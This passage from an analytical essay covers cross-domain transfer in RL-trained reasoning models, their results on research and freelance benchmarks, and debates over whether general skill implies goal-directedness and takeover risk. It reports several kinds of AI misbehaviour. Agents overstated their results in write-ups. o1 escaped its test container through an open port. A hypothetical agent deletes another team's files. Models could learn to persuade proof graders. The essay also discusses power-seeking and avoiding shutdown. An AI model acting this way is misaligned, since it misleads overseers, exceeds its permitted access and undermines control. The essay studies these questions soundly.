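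| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

In the logic problems, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Training on these problems improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved its logic only a little. If every kind of training taught one general skill, logic and mathematics training should help each other by more similar amounts.

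Part of the science gain may have come from the model learning to present an answer properly. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but the model scored around 10% before mathematics training and only 19.6% after it.

Mathematics may not even be a particularly good subject to transfer from. At the University of Toronto, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, found that training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while the same amount of mathematics raised them by only 5.0. They explain such differences by comparing the changes that each domain makes to the model's weights. Let *g*ₐ and *g*ᵦ be the gradients for domains A and B, which are lists of numbers showing how the error in each domain responds to each weight. After one small training step of size *η* on A, the error on B changes by approximately:

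−*η*(*g*ₐ · *g*ᵦ)

In a toy model with two weights, *g*ₐ might be (3, 1) and *g*ᵦ might be (1, 2). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 3 + 2 = 5, so training on A also reduces the error on B. If *g*ᵦ were (−1, 1), the result would be −2, and training on A would increase the error on B. The team used a version of this comparison to choose which domain to train on next, and scored up to 2.8 points higher than with a schedule that didn't use it.

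### Why practice in one subject helps in another

One explanation is that practice teaches new general skills, such as testing a guess or going back after a mistake. Another is elicitation, meaning the model acquired the relevant skills in initial training and practice in reasoning makes it use them more reliably. A third is that the model simply learns to write longer and more careful answers.

The results suggest that elicitation explains much of the transfer between mathematics and programming. In Cheng, Hao and colleagues' experiments, the domains that gained most from training on other domains were probably the most common ones in the models' initial training data. The subject of the extra training also seems to matter surprisingly little. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on chat requests, with another model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and programming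 nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence by testing how many problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. After mathematics training, Qwen's score on CodeContests rose from 19.7% to 25.8% with one attempt, but only from 63.1% to 63.7% with 1,024 attempts. The training made the model more likely to solve programming problems that it could already solve occasionally, but hardly increased the number it could solve at all.

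Other results are harder to explain by elicitation alone. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7-billion-weight model that received supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on puzzles, without any mathematics. The share of very hard mathematics problems it solved within 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. The paper's proposed explanation is that both subjects use the same operations, such as making hypotheses, checking and backtracking. The model could still have learned those operations in its initial training, since 32 attempts are too few to show everything it could do before the puzzle training.

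Cheng, Huang and colleagues also tested the Qwen base model on BoxNet, a reasoning task at which it rarely succeeded. Mathematics training raised the share of problems the model solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. This is better evidence of wider ability, though training could also have made a very rare method common enough to appear within those attempts.

Longer answers probably account for some of the gains. During part of Chen and colleagues' mathematics training, the smaller model's average answer grew from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens, while its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 55% to 62%. But Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that answers became shorter during training on programming, logic and tables, even as the models improved, so length can't be the whole explanation. A model could still become more careful without writing more. Comparing trained and untrained models at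 the same answer length would help show how much of the gain comes from length.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how changing a model's preferred strategies could produce both gains and losses. In a simplified model with one training problem *x* and one new problem *x*′, the probability of choosing strategy *z* changes as follows:

*P*after(*z* | *x*′) ∝ *P*before(*z* | *x*′) × [*P*after(*z* | *x*) / *P*before(*z* | *x*)]ᶜ

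The exponent *c* measures how similar the two problems are in the model's internal representation, and ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model can either test small cases first or guess a formula. Training on the practice problem raises the probability of testing small cases there from 25% to 75%. On the new problem, the model tested small cases first 20% of the time before this training.

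If *c* is 1, the calculation multiplies 0.2 by 3 and the remaining 0.8 by one third. After rescaling, the probability of testing small cases is about 69%. If *c* is 0, the probability stays at 20%, and neither value of *c* adds a new strategy. If the new problem requires guessing a formula instead, the shift toward testing small cases would make the model worse at it.

This fits much of the evidence, but real models may also learn new methods. Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared Qwen's answers before and after training and found that 12.7% of the later answers used a method absent from 16 earlier attempts at the same question. The trained model still used fewer methods per question overall, averaging 2.66 instead of 3.24.

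### Where transfer fails or turns negative

Training on one domain can damage a model's skills in others. In an experiment in *Breaking Barriers* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics steadily improved mathematics scores while the average for other domains stayed below its starting level, and the gap widened as training continued. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often reduced programming performance.

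Harder practice problems can increase this risk. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one copy of a model on ordinary mathematics problems and another on harder ones. The copy trained on harder problems scored higher on the 2024 AIME (21.7% compared with 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval, a set of fairly simple programming tasks (73.1% compared with 82.3%). The two copies scored nearly the same on LiveCodeBench. Preparing a model for a difficult contest in one subject could therefore make it worse at easy tasks in another.

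The order in which a model trains on different domains also affects its scores. When Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. With mathematics first and science second, its science score reached 40.8%. Nvidia had to guard against similar losses when it ordered the training stages of Nemotron-Cascade 2.

Pang and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* that transfer can fail even within a narrow type of task. In an artificial programming exercise, they gave a model a function's code and one of its outputs, and asked for two inputs that would produce that output. For example, a function might replace each digit with its remainder after division by 5. If the output is 31, the first digit of the input must be 3 or 8 and the second must be 1 or 6. The model can work this out directly, or it can try 00,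 01, 02 and so on until it finds inputs that work.

After training on 18 functions, the model solved about 90% of similar tasks that used six new functions, mostly by direct reasoning. But its accuracy fell to 6% on functions whose outputs had a different length from their inputs. On these, it often abandoned direct reasoning and tried possible inputs until it ran out of space. Pang and Wang then trained another copy on a mixture of tasks, including some with functions that had only one possible input for each output. This copy did much better on the difficult cases, although the added tasks were less like them. A model can learn a good method and still fail to use it when the problem changes, and more varied training can help.

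### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Early studies found that reinforcement learning transferred better than supervised fine-tuning. Huan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base to imitate a larger model's correct mathematics solutions. It became much better at mathematics, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 29.7% to 21.9%. Reinforcement learning had raised the base model's score to 40.6%. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which changes its behavior less than training it to copy another model's answers.

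In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' 2026 experiment, imitation reduced LiveCodeBench scores to 18.8% for Qwen and 8.9% for Gemma. But Qwen learned much more mathematics from imitation than from reinforcement learning, and also did better on GPQA-Diamond, so it could still reason outside mathematics.

Some of the apparent losses may come from answers in the wrong format. After imitation, both models scored 0% on HaluEval, which asks whether a text contains false information. Guessing yes or no should get about half the answers right, so a score of zero suggests that the models had stopped answering in the expected format.

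*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons gave supervised fine-tuning too little data. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on twelve other tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem produced a lower average, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem, including failures. When Hou and colleagues also gave supervised fine-tuning about 138,000 attempts, it transferred just as well, and using a mixture of solutions from two models improved transfer further.

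That result weakens the claim that only reinforcement learning transfers. But 90% of the best mixture came from a model that had already undergone reinforcement learning, so the supervised training was partly copying what that model had learned. Training time may also matter, since *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduces the poor transfer from short supervised training but reports a different outcome after longer training.

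### What the experiments suggest about the 2025 contest systems

The contest systems were probably much larger than the models in these experiments, most of which had between 1.7 billion and 32 billion weights. Within that range, the main pattern seems to persist as models get larger. Mathematics training helped Chen and colleagues' two models by similar amounts, and Cheng, Hao and colleagues found the same difference between subjects at both 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

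Evidence from very large models is still limited. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a model with a trillion weights on 1,700 programming tasks and improved its scores on six outside benchmarks. Those benchmarks also tested programming or computer work, so the result shows transfer to new kinds of task but not from programming to mathematics. The three work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks and has an interest in showing their value. They also cite their group's earlier work, in which training a model on office tasks, without software engineering, raised its score on a programming benchmark from 20.5% to 26.3%.

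The type of mathematics is a more serious difference. These experiments mostly rewarded short answers that a computer could check, and Chen and colleagues removed proof questions from their data. OpenAI's IMO model had to write full proofs. Practice at finding gaps in an argument might transfer to programming better or worse than practice at calculating an answer, and these experiments don't test which.

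Brown's account of a mathematics model that also turned out to be good at programming is plausible given the gains on LiveCodeBench. But those gains were mostly modest, and Cheng, Hao and colleagues found less transfer to difficult tests than to easy ones. An IOI gold medal requires solving very difficult problems, so mathematics training alone is unlikely to explain OpenAI's result. Developers also have good reason to train on both subjects, because mixed training matched or beat single-domain training in experiments by both Cheng, Hao and colleagues and the Toronto team.

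## How the same kind of models do on research and paid work

A person or a computer can mark a contest answer quickly, and most of the transfer experiments used similar tests. If contest success reflects general problem-solving skill, later reasoning models should also do well on open-ended work, which has no automatic check and where experts may disagree about what counts as success. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Models now solve famous open problems and complete many paid projects, but they are much less reliable at choosing a research direction or judging an idea.

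### Open problems in mathematics

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics or given a scaffold for searching through proof strategies. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that in October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to turn around, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

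These proofs show that the models' ability isn't limited to problems designed to be solvable, which the olympiad medals alone couldn't show. The people who set an olympiad problem know that a student can solve it within hours, but nobody knew whether the local smoothing conjecture was true.

Proofs are still easier to check than most research. *Our First Proof submissions*, OpenAI's account of an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems, notes that the attempts are hard to verify without expert review. But a day after OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof, the company had a version of it in Lean, so a computer could check every step.

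People may also choose which problem the models work on. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI began working on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, after its researchers heard rumours that two other famous problems had been solved. It used roughly 10,000 agents and spent "millions of dollars" on computation. Solving such a problem takes great mathematical ability, but the models didn't have to decide that it was worth solving.

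### Longer tasks and paid projects

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it estimates how long each task would take a human expert and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The time horizon is the task length at which the chance is 50%. If *h* is the horizon and *t* is the human time for a task, the curve has the form:

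odds of success = (*h* / *t*)ᵇ

The exponent *b* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *b* is 1 and a model has a horizon of eight hours. Its odds of success are 2 to 1 (67%) on a four-hour task and 4 to 1 (80%) on a two-hour task. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the model can reliably do a day's work.

The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. These are mostly software tasks. Each doubling also doesn't reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and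 found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Models do less well on the messier tasks that companies give them. OpenAI reported weaker performance on real tasks from its employees than on the more checkable tasks in METR's original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that, at an 80% success rate, METR-style estimates of task length are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. By the first ratio, a model credited with 33-hour tasks would complete only about one-hour tasks at OpenAI at the same success rate. Naam inferred the METR-style estimates from a general index of ability, so the ratios are rough, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain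 so large a gap.

Freelance projects provide better evidence of breadth. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real paid projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Automated tests can't grade this kind of work, so the rise is hard to dismiss as skill at passing them.

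Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. A model could match a professional on two projects in five and still miss that standard, because it would fall short on the other three.

### Choosing experiments

Research also requires deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this separately from programming, using eight machine-learning tasks on topics such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test described each experiment and interpreted the result, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run had up to 40 hours of computation on one processor. Twenty-four experts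 worked under the same limits, and the best expert attempt on each task set the baseline.

The main measure is how much computation a model needs to match an expert. If the expert takes all 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model passes it after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Recent models have mainly become faster at reaching good results. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of computation, had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

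They can also be careless with evidence. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was less able to tell a real improvement from luck.

Every TasteVal task gives the model a score to raise, which makes the work more like a heuristic programming contest than most research. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore hid the score and the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never attempted the harder version, so their results might have fallen too.

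Jaffe and Sherburn found no new ideas in the models' work. They had another model classify 540 submissions, and none contained a component absent from the existing literature. The experts' submissions didn't either. Of those, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned one and 8% modified one. The tasks evidently rewarded skilled use of known methods, so the models' lack of invention isn't good evidence that they differ from people.

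### Research that needs a new idea

Epoch AI designed a test that does require invention, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Agents had to find a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the agents had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. The agents could measure whether a method improved performance, so the lack of a check can't fully explain their failure.

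*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on research with no target score. The agent received the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when a model for data tables receives data unlike its training data. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 for running the language model and a further budget for experiments. The papers' original authors graded its work a 2 and a 1 on a conference scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

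The agent did all the engineering. It ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in its rented machines. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected errors it couldn't resolve. Its research decisions were much worse. On the personas question, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. On the other question, it tried a few signals, which failed, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both runs ended with more than half the $3,000 unspent.

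More checking didn't solve the problem. Nvidia's proof systems had improved their answers by writing, judging and revising them, and the research agent followed a similar cycle. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human authors later named, and the agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft. But the agent mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. It seldom started again, which a badly chosen experiment may require, whereas a gap in a proof may be fixed by adding one more case.

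Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have appeared since, so the study can't show what the best systems could do by the end of the year.

Models may still speed up research considerably when people choose the direction. Newsroom America reports that METR found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. That estimate is hard to assess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR described as most informative in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

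### Judging ideas

METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5, the best model,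 agreed 60% of the time, and most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the results don't establish that Astra is worse than chance or that models have declined. But they suggest that a year of rapid progress elsewhere had brought little improvement on this test.

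TASTE and TasteVal reach different conclusions partly because TasteVal rewards experiments that work, while TASTE rewards agreement with researchers, who could be wrong about which proposal would succeed. But the researchers agree with each other much more often than the models agree with them, so their choices probably reflect something that the models miss.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. The gap is well supported, though all three also worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, so their essay does not independently confirm that study's findings. It is less certain that the gap is growing, because scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply and there is no common scale for comparing a longer software task with a better research proposal.

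### General skill or wider training

None of these results isolates the effect of skills transferring from one kind of task to another. Developers trained the 2026 models on far more kinds of task than the 2025 contest systems, and also changed the base models and the amount of computation. Some training now covers office work, so a model that completes a freelance project may be applying a general skill or may have practised hundreds of similar projects.

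The contrast between checkable and open-ended tasks doesn't settle this either, because we would expect much the same contrast under either explanation. Developers have given models the most practice on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and pointed out that companies had targeted both. Poor results elsewhere could mean that the models lack a general skill, or that open-ended tasks are harder.

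If the models have general skill, they should improve at kinds of task that no developer trained them for roughly as fast as they improve at contests, and targeted practice should add fairly little. If the results come from training that covers many kinds of task, models should stay weak at a new kind until developers add practice for it, then improve sharply at that task and similar ones. The most informative tests would use unfamiliar kinds of task with checkable results, because a vague standard of success could not then explain a low score.

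There is some evidence for each pattern. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that models may have become better at choosing experiments as a by-product of general progress, because companies may not yet be training for it directly. That would favour general skill, although their tasks resemble the optimisation work that models practise. Gong, Li and Zhou found something closer to the coverage pattern in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (2026). Eleven leading models averaged 31% when sorting management research pitches into four levels of quality, where guessing would give about 25%. Models did much better after further training on journals' publication decisions. They could evidently learn this kind of judgement, but had not acquired it by becoming strong at mathematics and programming.

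## The argument from general skill to goal-directedness

Suppose the best reasoning models do have general problem-solving skill, and not just training that covers many kinds of task. They might still have no goals beyond the tasks they receive. But some writers on AI risk have long argued that skill and goals tend to develop together. Applied to the 2025 contests, their argument has four premises:

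1. One training process produced success in several domains.
2. A process that does this has produced general problem-solving skill, not just a separate skill for each domain.
3. General problem-solving skill consists largely in finding actions that lead to outcomes.
4. A system that is good at finding such actions will tend to pursue outcomes beyond its training tasks.

If all four are true, we should expect the contest winners, or at least their more capable successors, to have general goal-directedness.

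The claims about skill and goals are older than the medals. Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated them online in September 2021. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Ngo is an AI researcher who was more optimistic. The institute's president, Nate Soares, moderated the debate and made a related argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, two months after the IMO results. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) opens by citing AI systems' ability to solve advanced mathematics problems as an example of rapid progress, not as evidence that the systems have goals.

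### Task-bound goal pursuit and goal-directedness

Goal-directedness extends across many situations, including ones the system was not trained on, while task-bound goal pursuit ends with the task. Similarly, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts defines a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

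Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up a slow program, and the agent's computer runs out of memory. A task-bound agent might find a method that needs less memory or move the work to another computer. It might even delete another team's files, so task-bound pursuit can be harmful. But the agent stops once the program is fast enough. If its next job is to translate a letter, the earlier aim doesn't affect the translation.

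A goal-directed agent would favour the same outcome in both jobs. It might try to acquire extra computing power while translating the letter, even though the translation doesn't require any. Persistence and ingenuity within one job can't show whether a system is goal-directed in this way. We would need to know whether it keeps favouring the same outcome when the job changes or ends.

In an intermediate case, a model might pursue any target its user sets, in many unfamiliar settings, and drop each target when the user sets another. This is a very broad ability, and it could be dangerous if misused. But the targets come from the user, and the model doesn't favour any outcome of its own across tasks.

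### From several successes to one general skill

The premise about a single training process is true of some systems. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 reached gold level in all three contests with one set of weights, and Brown said that one OpenAI model produced two of the company's results. But a single process can include separate training in each subject, as Nvidia's did.

Such direct training works best where developers can easily collect or generate many examples, as they can in contest mathematics and programming. It works much less well for jobs like running a company, because there are few chief executives to learn from and each decision depends on a lot of context. An AI would have to do such a job mostly by applying what it had learned from other tasks. We would therefore expect direct training to produce success in the contests even if the system couldn't generalise very far.

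Yudkowsky replied to this kind of objection with an analogy. Training a system to drive red cars also produces one that can drive blue cars, because the two tasks have so much in common. He thought people underestimate how much other tasks share. He pointed out that humans have a visual cortex but no part of the brain that evolved for designing cars, and they design cars anyway. He also recalled a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 later generalised more widely than even Yudkowsky had argued.

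The transfer experiments partly support him, since training on mathematics usually improved programming but did little for logic puzzles. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky described a test for whether a system has learned only shallow patterns, which is to give it an example slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails. Pang and Wang's model failed in much this way on a variation of its programming exercise, so a system can do a task very well and still have trouble with some slight variations of it.

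### Planning a proof and planning to change the world

Yudkowsky described problem-solving as a search for something that will produce a high-scoring result. We can write this as a formula. Let *x* be something the solver could choose, *f*(*x*) what happens as a result, and *s* the score of that result. The solver looks for:

the *x* that makes *s*(*f*(*x*)) as high as possible

In a programming contest, *x* is a program, *f*(*x*) is its output on the hidden tests, and *s* is the number of tests the program passes. In a plan to make someone rich, *x* is a series of actions, *f*(*x*) is what then happens in the world, and *s* is the person's wealth. Both problems fit the formula, so skill at one can seem like skill at the other.

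But the *f* in the second problem is very different. A proof's validity depends only on logic, while a plan to change the world has to allow for accidents, the planner's own situation and how other people will react. Money, influence and staying switched on help with almost any such plan, so a system that plans well in the world may find reasons to seek them, whatever outcome it is working towards. More computing time would help with a difficult proof too, but acquiring it can't be a step in the proof. To seek it, the system would have to start treating its own operation as part of the problem, which olympiad practice doesn't require.

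Ngo similarly argued in the dialogue that an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better at it than any human without having goals about the real world. Yudkowsky answered that "Human math is very much about goals", since people set out to prove smaller results on the way to larger ones. In the tournament problem, for example, the solver first aims to show that one new player always fits into the line. But this is a goal within the proof and no longer matters once the proof is finished.

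Yudkowsky also accepted much of Ngo's point about mathematics. He thought it plausible that someone could build a non-agentic superhuman theorem-prover, and that this would be much easier than building other powerful systems safely. He expected sufficiently superhuman skill at most things to generalise to taking over the world, but thought this would plausibly happen more slowly with theorem-proving. Yudkowsky is one of the best-known defenders of a link between skill and goals, yet he considered mathematics an area where that link might be weakest, so an IMO gold medal is poor evidence for goal-directedness even on his view.

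However, the theorem-prover he had in mind was rather different from the systems that won medals. It would memorise many shallow patterns, use a separate search procedure and write proofs for a computer to check. OpenAI's IMO model was a general reasoning model that wrote proofs for people to read, and its training probably covered much more than mathematics. Training on written proofs can also reward a model for persuading whoever marks them. In the dialogue, Ngo raised the general problem that feedback on plans may teach a system to produce plans that get good feedback instead of good plans. Model judges sometimes give credit to flawed proofs, as Nvidia's did, so a model could be rewarded for this kind of persuasion without having a goal outside its task.

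Science requires more contact with the world than mathematics does. Yudkowsky argued that it is riskier because people have to understand and judge the results, and because the system has to form hypotheses about the real world and often has to design experiments. Designing an experiment means looking for actions whose consequences will distinguish between hypotheses, which is already a kind of planning in the world. A system that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would fall between a mathematician and an active scientist.

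By that standard, the research agents of 2026 are more relevant to the argument than the medal winners, because they choose experiments and manage rented computers, though they are still given the question and the budget. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much such differences matter. Ngo thought a system could have a little or a lot of the ability to reason about causing things in the world, depending on its training. Yudkowsky cared less about the amount than about what a system needs to have that ability at all. His analogy was that someone in the 16th century who could make one mRNA vaccine could make a million about as easily.

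### From finding plans to pursuing them

A system that can find a plan doesn't necessarily carry it out. Ngo imagined one that receives a goal and a description of a situation, which might be entirely hypothetical, and writes a plan that would achieve the goal. He argued that such a system reasons about consequences without trying to bring any of them about, unlike an agent that chooses its words and actions to achieve something.

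Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was coherent and that such a planner might be somewhat safer. But he thought people would overestimate the difference, because if someone gave the planner a description of the actual world and connected its output to tools, it would become the dangerous kind of agent with no change to its internals. He said that kind of agent was "only one line of outer shell command away", meaning a trivial change to the code around the model would be enough.

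In his notes on the debate, Soares similarly wrote that consequentialism (aiming at outcomes) is "in the plan, not the cognition". If a plan for founding a company works almost every time, whatever competitors do, it must contain ways to notice and correct for problems. It therefore steers events towards one result no matter who or what wrote it. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* also attributes the danger to the difficulty of searching for powerful plans, not to the AI that makes the decisions.

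These points are serious reasons for caution, but they don't support the premise that a skilled system will tend to pursue outcomes of its own. If the danger is in the plan, a system with no lasting preferences could still produce that plan. Whoever adds the line of code also chooses the goal, at least at first. The argument shows that general planning skill could easily become part of a goal-directed system, but not that the skill already includes goal-directedness.

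The argument also applies mainly to plans much more ambitious than a contest answer. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah (2022) summarises Yudkowsky's claim in the dialogue as being about AI systems that produce high-impact plans capable of rewriting the world. A proof that a new player fits into a line has no such effect, however hard it was to find.

### Long tasks and wanting

In his 2023 post, Soares argued that the ability to complete long tasks and the tendency to want things are nearly the same fact. He used "want" only "in the behaviorist sense", which involves no claim about feelings. An AI wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many different obstacles. In an example he borrowed from Yudkowsky, we might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself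 with apples and plugged itself in.

Soares argues that long real-world tasks always run into surprises. A system that switches to a different target after each surprise will seldom finish what it started. One that finishes reliably must keep returning to its target, which is what he means by "wanting". He acknowledges that the conclusion follows almost from the definition.

But the definition doesn't specify how broad a system's wants must be. Soares mentions a chess program, which wants checkmate in the behaviourist sense because it can win however its opponent moves. That want is limited to the chessboard, and the program doesn't try to arrange more games or stop anyone from closing it. Similarly, a reasoning model that keeps revising code until it passes every test has a want that lasts only as long as the problem. Soares's argument works well for task-bound goal pursuit, but it needs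 something more to establish general goal-directedness.

Soares adds a second claim that could fill the gap, that a system trained to achieve one target may end up wanting something else. He gives the example of human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which led to more descendants in ancestral conditions. The later invention of birth control made it clear that people had never been aiming at descendants as such. An AI trained on long tasks could likewise acquire aims that only overlapped with its tasks, and keep pursuing them elsewhere. He describes this claim as "supported here by even less argument" than the first.

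In a comment on Soares's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in the behaviourist sense, but he thought Soares overstated how closely this is connected with long tasks. A language model can be useful on a long project without wanting the project to succeed, for instance if its user asks at each stage for a way around the latest obstacle. The user and the model together keep returning to the target, but the model only answers questions. A defender of Soares could fairly reply that the combined system still wants something in his sense. But if the user can change the system's target at any time, we can't use what the system wants to predict what the model will do on other tasks.

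A critical review below Soares's post adds that an AI could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and that the desire for integrity could prevail when the two conflict. It also suggests that developers might avoid the danger by building an AI's wants so that they don't extend to new situations, or by keeping people involved instead of letting an AI pursue long goals alone. The reviewer accepts that all three approaches may be difficult in practice.

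According to SuperSummary's study guide to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training on difficult and varied problems strengthens general skills such as building mental models, noticing surprises and persisting through obstacles. They argue that together these skills can make a system behave as if it wants things. Their example is a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1, in which the model had to break into a server and obtain a file. The server failed to start, so o1 found an open port, broke into the program that hosted the test and copied the file directly.

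This was a resourceful solution that the test's designers hadn't intended, and it shows why a model can be a security problem even when it pursues only its assigned task. But the file was the target the task had set. The example would be better evidence of goal-directedness if o1 had taken something the task didn't call for, or had kept using its access after getting the file.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that what an AI ends up wanting has no reliable relationship to what developers train it for (chapter 4 of the book, "You Don't Get What You Train For", listed in the online *Resources for Chapter 4*). If they are right, a high contest score reveals little about a model's wider aims, because models with many different aims could earn it. The medals would then be weak evidence either way about goal-directedness.

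### Would training on contests select for wider goals?

One way to assess the step from skill to goals is to ask whether having goals would earn a model more reward in training. Ngo proposed a similar measure for an AI that designs tiny machines, comparing the extra reward it would get from starting to model humans with the extra reward from getting better at engineering. A contest model appears to gain no extra reward from caring about anything after its final submission, since nothing later affects its score. Ngo expected systems that mostly answer questions to lack many of the traits needed to achieve goals in the world, because training would do little to reward those traits.

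He also thought that people's goals reflect their history more than their intelligence. Human ancestors spent their days surviving in a dangerous environment rather than solving mathematics problems. Each new generation had to learn almost everything again, because genes carry little knowledge. Yudkowsky accepted these differences, but replied that removing five reasons for something to go wrong doesn't help much if two remain.

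He mainly responded to the proposed measure by arguing that abilities can appear without being directly rewarded. Building nuclear power plants never led humans to have more children. Humans could build them because the same genes that helped their ancestors make stone tools and outwit each other also made nuclear engineering possible. By analogy, training on olympiad problems could produce abilities that nobody rewarded.

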